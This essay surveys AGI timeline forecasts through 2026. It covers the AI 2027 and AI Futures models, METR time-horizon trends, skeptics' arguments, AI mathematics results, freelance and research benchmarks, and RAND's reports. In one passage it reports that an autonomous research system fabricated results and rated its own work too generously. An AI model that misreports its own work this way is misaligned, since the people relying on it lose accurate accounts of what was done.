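*Comments on AI 2027* objects that listing gaps has a poor record as a forecasting method, because people are bad at guessing what a job requires and keep finding new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. One of the forecasters conceded in reply that people had once thought a chess champion would need general intelligence, but argued that the distance between earlier benchmarks and real work had usually been more obvious. The objection is a good one. Lifland's allowance for everything he hadn't thought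 of was five and a half months, less than his allowance for cost and speed alone, though its 80% range went up to 30 months.

The forecasters also considered matters outside the models, such as politics and the economy, before they settled on final dates. These were their medians for a superhuman coder when they published:

| | Trend in time horizons | RE-Bench and gaps | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
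| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch | None | 2032 | 2033 |

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. That was the authors' modal year, but every final median was later. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that events had been moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

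### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model. In this model, a company's researchers and computing power produce better algorithms. Better algorithms and more computing power lengthen the AI's time horizon, a longer horizon lets it do more of the coding, and automated coding speeds up the search for better algorithms. This loop leads first to the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding without human programmers. Next comes the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which must also match the best human researcher at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) follows, and then superintelligence, which is ahead of the best people by twice as much as they are ahead of the typical professional.

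After the Automated Coder arrives, the time horizon no longer affects the results. Progress then depends mostly on how fast AI's research taste improves and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The group estimated both from little data, and it trusted this part of the model less than the part that predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive.

At Lifland's middle settings, the new model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2031, almost five years later than the January 2027 date from the old trend method with shrinking doubling times. Very little of this change came from new evidence about AI. About two years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. That assumption changed partly because the bug was fixed and partly because the new model accounted for each improvement in algorithms being harder to find than the last. Three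 other changes added about a year each: assuming slower growth in staff and computing power, including the computing power that experiments use, and revising estimates of other inputs.

The old forecast was therefore too early largely because of modeling mistakes. But the correction may have gone too far. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues found that AI was already speeding up research far more than they had expected from the new model.

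Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for errors he hadn't found and a possible shortage of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo's version gave 2029, which he moved to 2030, with SAR a year later. Both have since moved their forecasts earlier.

The result is extremely sensitive to one of the model's 33 inputs, the rate at which doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original paper, says in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this setting alone could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, making every doubling take the same time moved the date from 2029 to 2034. Shortening those equal doublings to about four months moved it to 2030.

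The required horizon is another guess. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the AI would need a horizon of 100 years. He settled on three years, then cut this to one in April 2026 because, as Kokotajlo and colleagues explain, Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change in judgment brings the date forward by about six months.

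### A model without time horizons

Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to settle these questions, so he built an eight-input model that doesn't use it. The main quantity is *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If AI does its share almost instantly and people do the rest, research labor becomes 1 / (1 − *f*) times as productive. Automating half the tasks doubles productivity, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

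Kwa assumed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and that it rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) grows. In the middle of his range, raising *f* from 50% to 73% takes 17 times as much effective compute, and raising it from 37.5% to 99% takes about two million times as much. He assumed that each year algorithms were becoming five times as efficient and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that rate, a two-million-fold increase takes ln(2,000,000) / ln(13), or about 5.7 years, so *f* would reach 99% in the autumn of 2031.

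In the full model, AI speeds up work on algorithms, growth in computing power slows after 2029, and the median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa made several deliberately cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the research and that its growth doesn't become superexponential. A date in the early 2030s therefore doesn't depend on the most disputed feature of the AI Futures Project's models. But Kwa's result doesn't independently support their dates, because he took many of his inputs from other timelines models and from asking colleagues. He also notes that nobody can test the model on earlier years, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

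### Curves that reach infinity

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, as the forecast assumes, and the first takes 4.5 months, then infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The time horizon would therefore become infinite in December 2028. The forecast date for a superhuman coder would hardly change if the required horizon were ten million years instead of ten, or if AI had started with a horizon of one second instead of 15 minutes. Critics argued that a forecast shouldn't be so insensitive to the evidence it starts from.

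The forecasters have a fair answer to part of this. An infinite horizon means only that there is no task length at which people do better than the AI, which has to become true if AI ever surpasses people at everything. It doesn't require infinite ability. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. Lifland also replied that nobody should keep the same probability of superexponential growth after changing the starting point to one second, because the arguments for such growth are stronger when horizons are long.

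But these arguments don't show that the curve was already bending upward in 2025. In May, Lifland revised the model so that superexponential growth was less likely at first and became more likely as horizons lengthened. This delayed the trend method's median by five months. Other corrections mattered more, and together they moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029.

METR's measurements through March 2025 also fit a steady exponential much better than a curve that reaches infinity. The faster pace since 2024 could be the start of an upward bend, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* plausibly attributes it to companies quickly expanding reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error from rewards. Once that training uses a large share of their computing power, they can no longer expand it so fast, so progress should return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo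 leaned toward this explanation too when the group published the AI Futures Model.

### Human timings and reliability

METR's timings come from people who were new to the code. On some of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. Unfamiliarity with the code lengthens the timings, but leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at tasks longer than a minute succeeded.

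If the human timings are wrong by the same factor at every task length, the trend keeps its slope and only the date changes, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the horizon of any one model. A factor of 5 to 18 shifts the date by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months if each doubling takes four months. An error that changes with task length is a bigger problem, and METR can't rule that out because it has human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It considers any measured horizon above 16 hours unreliable, so forecasts of month-long tasks rely on a part of the curve that nobody has measured well.

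Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different irregularity. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models covered the easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, which must have made some of the recent growth look more impressive than it was. But growth stayed fast afterward. On METR's newer tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months. That comparison uses only two models, and both estimates have wide error margins.

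The horizon for 80% success has been doubling at almost the same rate as the horizon for 50%, so the common objection that succeeding half the time isn't good enough for real work has little bearing on the trend. *AI 2027* used the 80% figure in any case.

Much higher reliability could take considerably longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea that an AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. If so, its horizon for 99% success is only about 1/69 of its horizon for 50%. Closing that gap takes six more doublings, or two years at four months each. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend but can't measure it properly, since even a few faulty tasks would keep every AI below 99%.

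### Whether software tasks are representative

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. The tasks have clear instructions and answers a program can check, and they don't involve other people. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length. However, it had improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. METR later found exponential growth in other fields too, but the horizons were very different, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

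If AI is further behind on messy work but improving at it just as fast, the forecast date only moves later. A hundredfold shorter time horizon would put AI 6.6 doublings behind, a delay of a little over two years if each doubling takes four months. The objection is much more serious if progress is slower on work that can't be checked automatically. That could happen because reinforcement learning works best when a program can reward correct answers. METR's messier tasks still had automatic scoring, so they were a weak test of this. When METR had people judge AI's work as a whole, AI performed substantially worse.

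In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a harder set of tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that AI was weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, and AI was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in ability, but measuring how fast it is closing would require repeated tests on the same judgment tasks. For now, the time-horizon trend is much better evidence about when AI will automate coding than about when it will reach SAR or AGI.

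## The case for slower progress and what has happened to it

People who expect AGI to take decades usually make one of two arguments. One is that current methods lack something general intelligence needs, so scaling them up won't be enough. The other is that AI is improving quickly, but companies and institutions will take decades to make full use of it.

Skeptics often combine two arguments for slower progress. In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert, cites both AI's "jagged" performance and the inertia of the real world to explain why many people had moved their timelines later over the previous year. Jagged performance would delay AGI itself, but inertia would delay only its effects, so it is compatible with AGI in 2028.

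### The argument that something is missing

The argument has three premises:

1. General intelligence requires an ability that today's AI lacks.
2. More data, computing power and training of the current kind won't produce that ability.
3. Researchers will take a long time to find a method that does.

A late AGI date needs all three, but skeptics mostly defend the first two, and they disagree about which ability is missing.

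Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks AI still lacks an understanding of the physical world. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. World models are meant to predict the effects of an action before the AI takes it.

LeCun supports this with a calculation described by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each. That is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes of visual data. He concludes that text alone will never lead to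 human-level AI.

But the two amounts are about equal, so the calculation doesn't show that the model was trained on too little data. The argument depends on sight carrying a kind of information that text leaves out. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of those 115 terabytes and still develop normal intelligence, though they learn from touch and movement. Leading models now also train on images, so a limit on models trained only on text may not apply to them.

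François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, thinks the missing ability is learning new skills efficiently. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a system can have many skills but little intelligence if it needed huge amounts of practice to learn each one. He published a set of puzzles, ARC, to test how efficiently a system learns. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other.

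Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable on anything too different from their training data, and that they must be combined with software that follows explicit rules. He also expects AI to improve mostly in fields where a program can check the answers.

Many researchers share some version of this doubt. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025 as part of its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76% of 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result supports only the second premise, though people often cite it as evidence for long timelines. The question wasn't about when AGI would arrive, and a researcher could expect scaling to fail and still expect a better method within five years.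 It also didn't specify what counts as a current approach. Companies have since trained their models with far more reinforcement learning and run them in large teams, which a respondent might or might not call scaling up.

### What happened to the skeptics' predictions

In a January 2022 podcast interview, LeCun made an unusually testable claim. He said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because he believed no text explained this. Chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year.

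LeCun's recent examples are harder to dismiss. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that no company had a fully self-driving car or a robot that could do a task without being trained for it, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. He accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, and attributed this to the predictable sequences in those fields. If he is right, HLMI could be a long way off, but his examples are much less relevant to LEAP's date for AGI, which doesn't depend on physical work.

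Chollet's ARC puzzles are the clearest case of a skeptic correctly identifying a gap in AI models' abilities that soon narrowed. GPT-3 scored zero on ARC in 2020, and GPT-4o still scored only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but not AGI, and in March 2025 his organization released a harder version on which the leading models scored in single digits. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on that version in February 2026. When a third version, made of small games without instructions, was released in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%.

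Chollet was right that larger models of the old kind wouldn't solve the original puzzles, but companies found a method that did. The second version of the puzzles stayed hard for less than a year, so low scores at the launch of the third are weak evidence of a lasting barrier.

In May 2022 Marcus made his doubts testable by offering to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks were to understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that AI can do much of the last task, but cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen still looks hard.

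### The mathematics of 2026

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list the year's main results. In May AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and in October it released answers to hundreds of other open questions. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

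In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner the night before whether such a proof was still several years away. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library said the next day that they had "full confidence" in it, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035, according to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

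Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He pointed out that a brilliant mathematician had guided the AI for months. The work also relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years, and no such library exists for medicine or business. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which led to little outside chess.

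His point about human guidance applies to the Riemann proof but not to every result that month. Three days later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and described their own work as checking and simplifying. The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and does freelance projects.

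Marcus also calls the proof inelegant, citing a length of 250,000 pages. Landymore reports that Alpöge gave this figure as a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. By November 25 there was a version with only 76,000 lines of Lean, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed. De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should help people understand why something is true, and that AI's proofs don't. That may be a good reason to value these proofs less, but it has no bearing on how capable AI is.

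Marcus's point about checking remains. After OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the new system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean with no generality. Mathematics can't settle which it was, so finding out requires looking at work that no program can check.

### Freelance projects and open-ended research

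The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is the best such test because people judge the results. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. The projects had taken about 29 hours on average. The judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and pass it if they think a client would find it at least as good.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about 21%. These results weaken the missing-ingredient argument more than the Riemann proof does, because if AI could improve only where a program checks the answers, its score on these projects should have stayed low.

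The index leaves out much of what makes jobs hard. Each project comes with a complete brief and the files it needs, and none requires teamwork or a long exchange with the client. Even so, the best AI still fails on almost three in five projects.

Skeptics have better evidence from research, where someone has to decide what is worth doing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues gave an AI system the research questions behind two new machine learning papers and let it do the research on its own. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from the journal *Nature*, describes the test. The system used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

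The system was good at the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments, wrote decent literature reviews and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, reviewed its own work too generously and left much of its time and computing unused. Kapoor concluded that full automation of open-ended research was still far off. Other researchers thought that better software around the model would have fixed some of these faults. Two papers and one system are too little evidence to settle the question, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

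In other tests, too, AI's judgment lags behind its technical skill. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. But they also cite an analysis that found AI's ability to direct its own experiments had doubled every three months since December 2025 and passed that of human experts. AI may therefore be learning to choose experiments sooner than it learns to choose questions.

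*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports Epoch AI's conclusion that AI still could not automate AI research. OpenAI's own figures are mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Programmers can test that kind of code by running it, so whether a program can check the work doesn't fully explain how well AI does it.

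As of December 2026, the first premise still looks plausible for physical work and for choosing research questions. The third has held up poorly, because AI has repeatedly overcome weaknesses within a few years of skeptics pointing them out.

### The argument that AI will spread slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Kapoor wrote with Arvind Narayanan, also a computer scientist at Princeton, is the best-known case for slow diffusion. It was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They describe this as their median outcome but don't give probabilities.

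Their reasoning starts from the premise that AI has effects when people use it, not when a company develops it. Between the two are several stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan, in a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gives a way to measure each one:

| Stage | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
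| Products | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably | Trials of whether users work better |
| Early adoption | People need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Companies must reorganize, and laws and norms must change | Economic statistics |

The last premise is that most of these limits lie outside the AI, so a smarter AI can't remove them by improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say this holds even if AI learns to improve its own design. They call their thesis "a very weak claim" and say some readers find it almost tautological. That description fits the claim that there are several stages, but not the claim that they will take decades, which would be false if AI transformed the economy within five years.

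People who expect slower progress cite electricity as their main precedent. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity had made business more efficient. The History News Network attributes the delay to factory layout. A steam-powered factory ran every machine from one huge engine through drive belts, so owners stacked the floors around the engine and put certain machines close to it. When they replaced the engine with an electric one but changed nothing else, productivity barely improved. The gains came after they redesigned the factory around the flow of work, with a separate motor for each machine.

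AI has reached each stage sooner than electricity did. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) measures the time from a breakthrough to the first usable product. Electricity took 14 years. Personal computers and AI each took about six, if AI's breakthrough was the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 and its first product was GPT-2 in 2019. Both took about four more years to reach a mass standard, the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in 2022. American productivity growth picked up around 1995, 14 years after the IBM PC. The same delay after ChatGPT would put AI's productivity boom in about 2036, regardless of when AGI arrives.

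### Developers who were slower with AI

The most famous evidence of a gap between capable models and useful products is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on the projects in the study for about five years on average. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, typically about two hours long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

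For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterward they believed they had needed 80, but they had actually needed 119, or 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning researchers had predicted 38%, so here the specialists were far too optimistic about AI, not too conservative.

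METR warned against applying the result to most programmers. The participants knew their code extremely well, more than half of them had never used Cursor, and the projects were large and had high standards. The models are also long out of date. The study also found that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. That finding may last, and it is a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time they save.

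Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that programmers from the original study finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, but METR thought both results probably understated the benefit. Some programmers had refused to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, and those were likely to be the people and tasks it helped most. The slowdown had probably disappeared within a year, while the case for slower progress assumes that such limits take decades to overcome.

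### Adoption and economic effects

Many people use AI, but most use it lightly. According to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies saw some effect on operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

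Light use limits how much AI can do for the economy. By Narayanan's figures, when about 40% of American adults used generative AI, it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Assuming that AI makes an assisted hour 25% more productive, this raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. If AI assisted with 20% of work hours at the same gain, productivity would be 5% higher. Spread over five years, that would add about a percentage point to annual growth, enough for economists to notice.

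Employment has changed more for some groups than for the economy as a whole. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites a 2025 finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other workers. The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. That fits an early effect of AI, although higher interest rates and earlier overhiring at technology companies may explain part of the decline.

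Radiology shows the risk of predicting job losses from AI's abilities alone. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that official projections have the profession growing for decades, and he doesn't think the growth is because radiologists are better than AI at any identifiable task.

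So far AI has had no large effect on total output or employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but nearly everyone else expected the same. Even the *AI 2027* scenario has only turmoil in the job market for junior programmers in late 2026, not mass unemployment or an economic boom. The absence of large effects is therefore weak evidence for slow diffusion. AI may also have had little effect because it wasn't good enough until recently. Most of the improvement on the Remote Labor Index came in the past year, and McKinsey published its survey in August, before the best current models came out. If diffusion is the limit, adoption should stay gradual through 2027 and 2028 even as AI becomes able to complete most of the index's projects, whereas adoption and profits should rise soon if the limit was ability.

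Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their thesis, though they now stress AI's power more. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still expect the speed of social change to depend on how fast people and organizations change. They also see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones, so they now use part of the missing-ingredient argument.

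Slow diffusion would probably delay the automation of AI research less than the automation of other work. Only a few companies would have to adopt AI for this purpose. They build it themselves, can reorganize around it at once, and need no regulator's approval to use it in their own laboratories. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously enough that their new research organization, STABL, will regularly test whether AI can do open-ended AI research.

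## RAND's AGI reports of 2025 and 2026

RAND's reputation as the cautious institution on AGI fits one report from spring 2025 much better than anything RAND has published since. A policy report can lag behind AI progress because its data are old, because its authors interpret recent data cautiously, or because they decline to give a date. Readers can easily confuse these reasons.

### Doubts about language models

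In *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers questioned whether making large language models larger would lead to AGI. *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, summarizes their reasons. The models give wrong answers confidently. They memorize instead of reasoning, so they make mistakes when simple problems are reworded. Good training text is finite, and energy costs are becoming too high. The researchers wanted the United States to back several approaches in its competition with China, including computers modeled on the brain and neural networks that incorporate physics.

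These doubts are about the route to AGI, so a reader could accept all of them and still expect AGI in the early 2030s by another route. Some researchers are trying to find one. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* lists world models and pure reinforcement learning among their approaches.

The two practical objections soon looked weaker. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, published by RAND's European arm in December 2025, Negele, Juijn and colleagues accept that a shortage of text may have reduced the returns from the first stage of training. But they say companies had found a way around it by expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model's own graded attempts at hard problems supply new training data. On energy, they cite an estimate that AI data centers could need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity.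 They expected power shortages to slow growth at most, because companies were already reviving nuclear plants, running on mobile gas generators and putting chips in tents to avoid waiting.

RAND's experts already disagreed about AGI in the spring of 2025. That March, Jim Mitre, who helps lead RAND's work on the geopolitics of AGI, told a Senate committee that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd write that leaders now face the possibility that AI could soon match or outdo people in nearly every area that matters to an economy or an army.

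### The window from 2030 to 2040

Negele and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, which leaves out physical jobs. They reviewed about 300 sources between July and November 2025, starting with other people's forecasts. One of their main sources was a review that Epoch AI published in January 2023. Epoch AI's staff had decided how much they trusted each existing forecast of transformative AI and averaged the forecasts accordingly:

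| Kind of forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| Forecasters' judgment | 25% | 57% | 88% |

The models give later dates partly because some of them leave out what AI can already do. Sarma and colleagues describe one by Tom Davidson that starts from Laplace's law of succession. In the rule's simplest form, the chance of success after *n* failed attempts is 1 / (*n* + 2) on the next one. If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, the chance of AGI was about 1.4% in 2023 and about 28% by 2050. These figures would be the same whether or not AI had learned to write software in the meantime. When Davidson also counted growth in computing power as progress toward AGI, his estimates were as early as the 2030s.

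After collecting forecasts, Negele and colleagues looked for a bottleneck in data, computing power or algorithms that would stop progress before AGI, and found no clear one. The computing power used for training was growing about fivefold a year, and every eight months better algorithms were halving the computation needed. Together these multiply effective compute by about 14 each year (5 × 2^1.5). Negele and colleagues also cite experts who were confident that training runs a thousand times larger than the largest so far would come before 2030.

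They concluded that AGI "could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040", with a real chance that it comes sooner. They gave the window no probability, so nobody will be able to score it properly. It is hard to call the window conservative by the standards of experts in general, since it ends seven years before the AI researchers' median for HLMI and ten years before LEAP's for AGI, and the Metaculus median of 2033 falls inside it. It looks late only in comparison with the forecasts of groups such as the AI Futures Project.

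One calculation does look cautious. Negele and colleagues write that if AI's time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, AI will succeed on half of month-long software tasks by 2031. METR measured a time horizon of 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. A month of work (167 hours) is 6.5 doublings from there, so the trend reaches it about 46 months later, in early 2029. They may have meant 2031 as an outer limit, but a reader would probably take it as the date the trend implies.

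### A review that endorses no date

RAND's 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues is the fullest statement of how its researchers see AGI forecasting. They endorse no date. Instead they sort experts into three camps, one of which they divide again:

| Camp | View | AGI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Current methods are enough if companies keep adding computing power | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
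| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Deep learning needs a few specific new ideas | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, skeptical end | Deep learning has basic limits, so researchers need a new method | 2050s or later |
| Economic skeptics | AI may advance quickly, but the economy will change slowly | Varies; economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Sarma and colleagues use Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as their example of the first camp. Gary Marcus is near the skeptical end of the second. Sarma and colleagues recognize that the economic skeptics don't belong on the same scale, because those skeptics are forecasting AI's effects rather than its capabilities.

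To tell which camp is right about capability, RAND researchers suggest watching the first training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both camps expect those models to score higher on benchmarks, but they disagree about whether the models will also get better at long problems unlike anything in their training.

They also rate each kind of evidence on how consistent and independent it is, which is different from how well it predicts AGI. Trends in computing power, capital investment and the general movement of forecasts toward earlier dates get a "high" rating. The continuation of scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's performance and the computation devoted to it, gets "medium". Specific AGI dates and forecasts of economic impact get "low".

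The "high" rating for the movement of forecasts gives too much credit for independence. AI researchers, Metaculus users and people who build models all saw ChatGPT in the same month, and many of them read one another's work. Sarma and colleagues cite Negele and colleagues as "an independent European policy assessment" that reached a similar conclusion. But RAND published that assessment too, three of its authors, including Negele, worked at the same RAND center that produced the review, and it drew on the same survey and the same forecasting site. Forecasts certainly moved to earlier dates, but the agreement among methods is weaker evidence that the move was justified than it would be if the methods were independent.

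Sarma and colleagues also write that the range of estimates has narrowed. That claim held up poorly in 2026, when LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 while members of the AI Futures Project moved their dates toward 2028.

Sarma and colleagues warn in their review that some credible forecasters, including the leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years, and that if these forecasters are right, events may overtake most of the preparations the review recommends. An institution with a settled belief in late AGI would be unlikely to publish that warning. Yet in a footnote Sarma and colleagues contradict it by calling the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". By their own account, building up unemployment insurance and retraining programs takes years of legislative and administrative work, so three extra years could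 decide whether those programs exist in time.

### Planning without a forecast

Sarma and colleagues give no date for AGI because they want governments to treat it as defense planners treat a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of September 11. Planners prepare for such events without first agreeing on how likely they are, because the events are plausible and would do enormous damage. Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. They think research funding should continue whatever the timeline, and that help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, provided governments build the programs beforehand.

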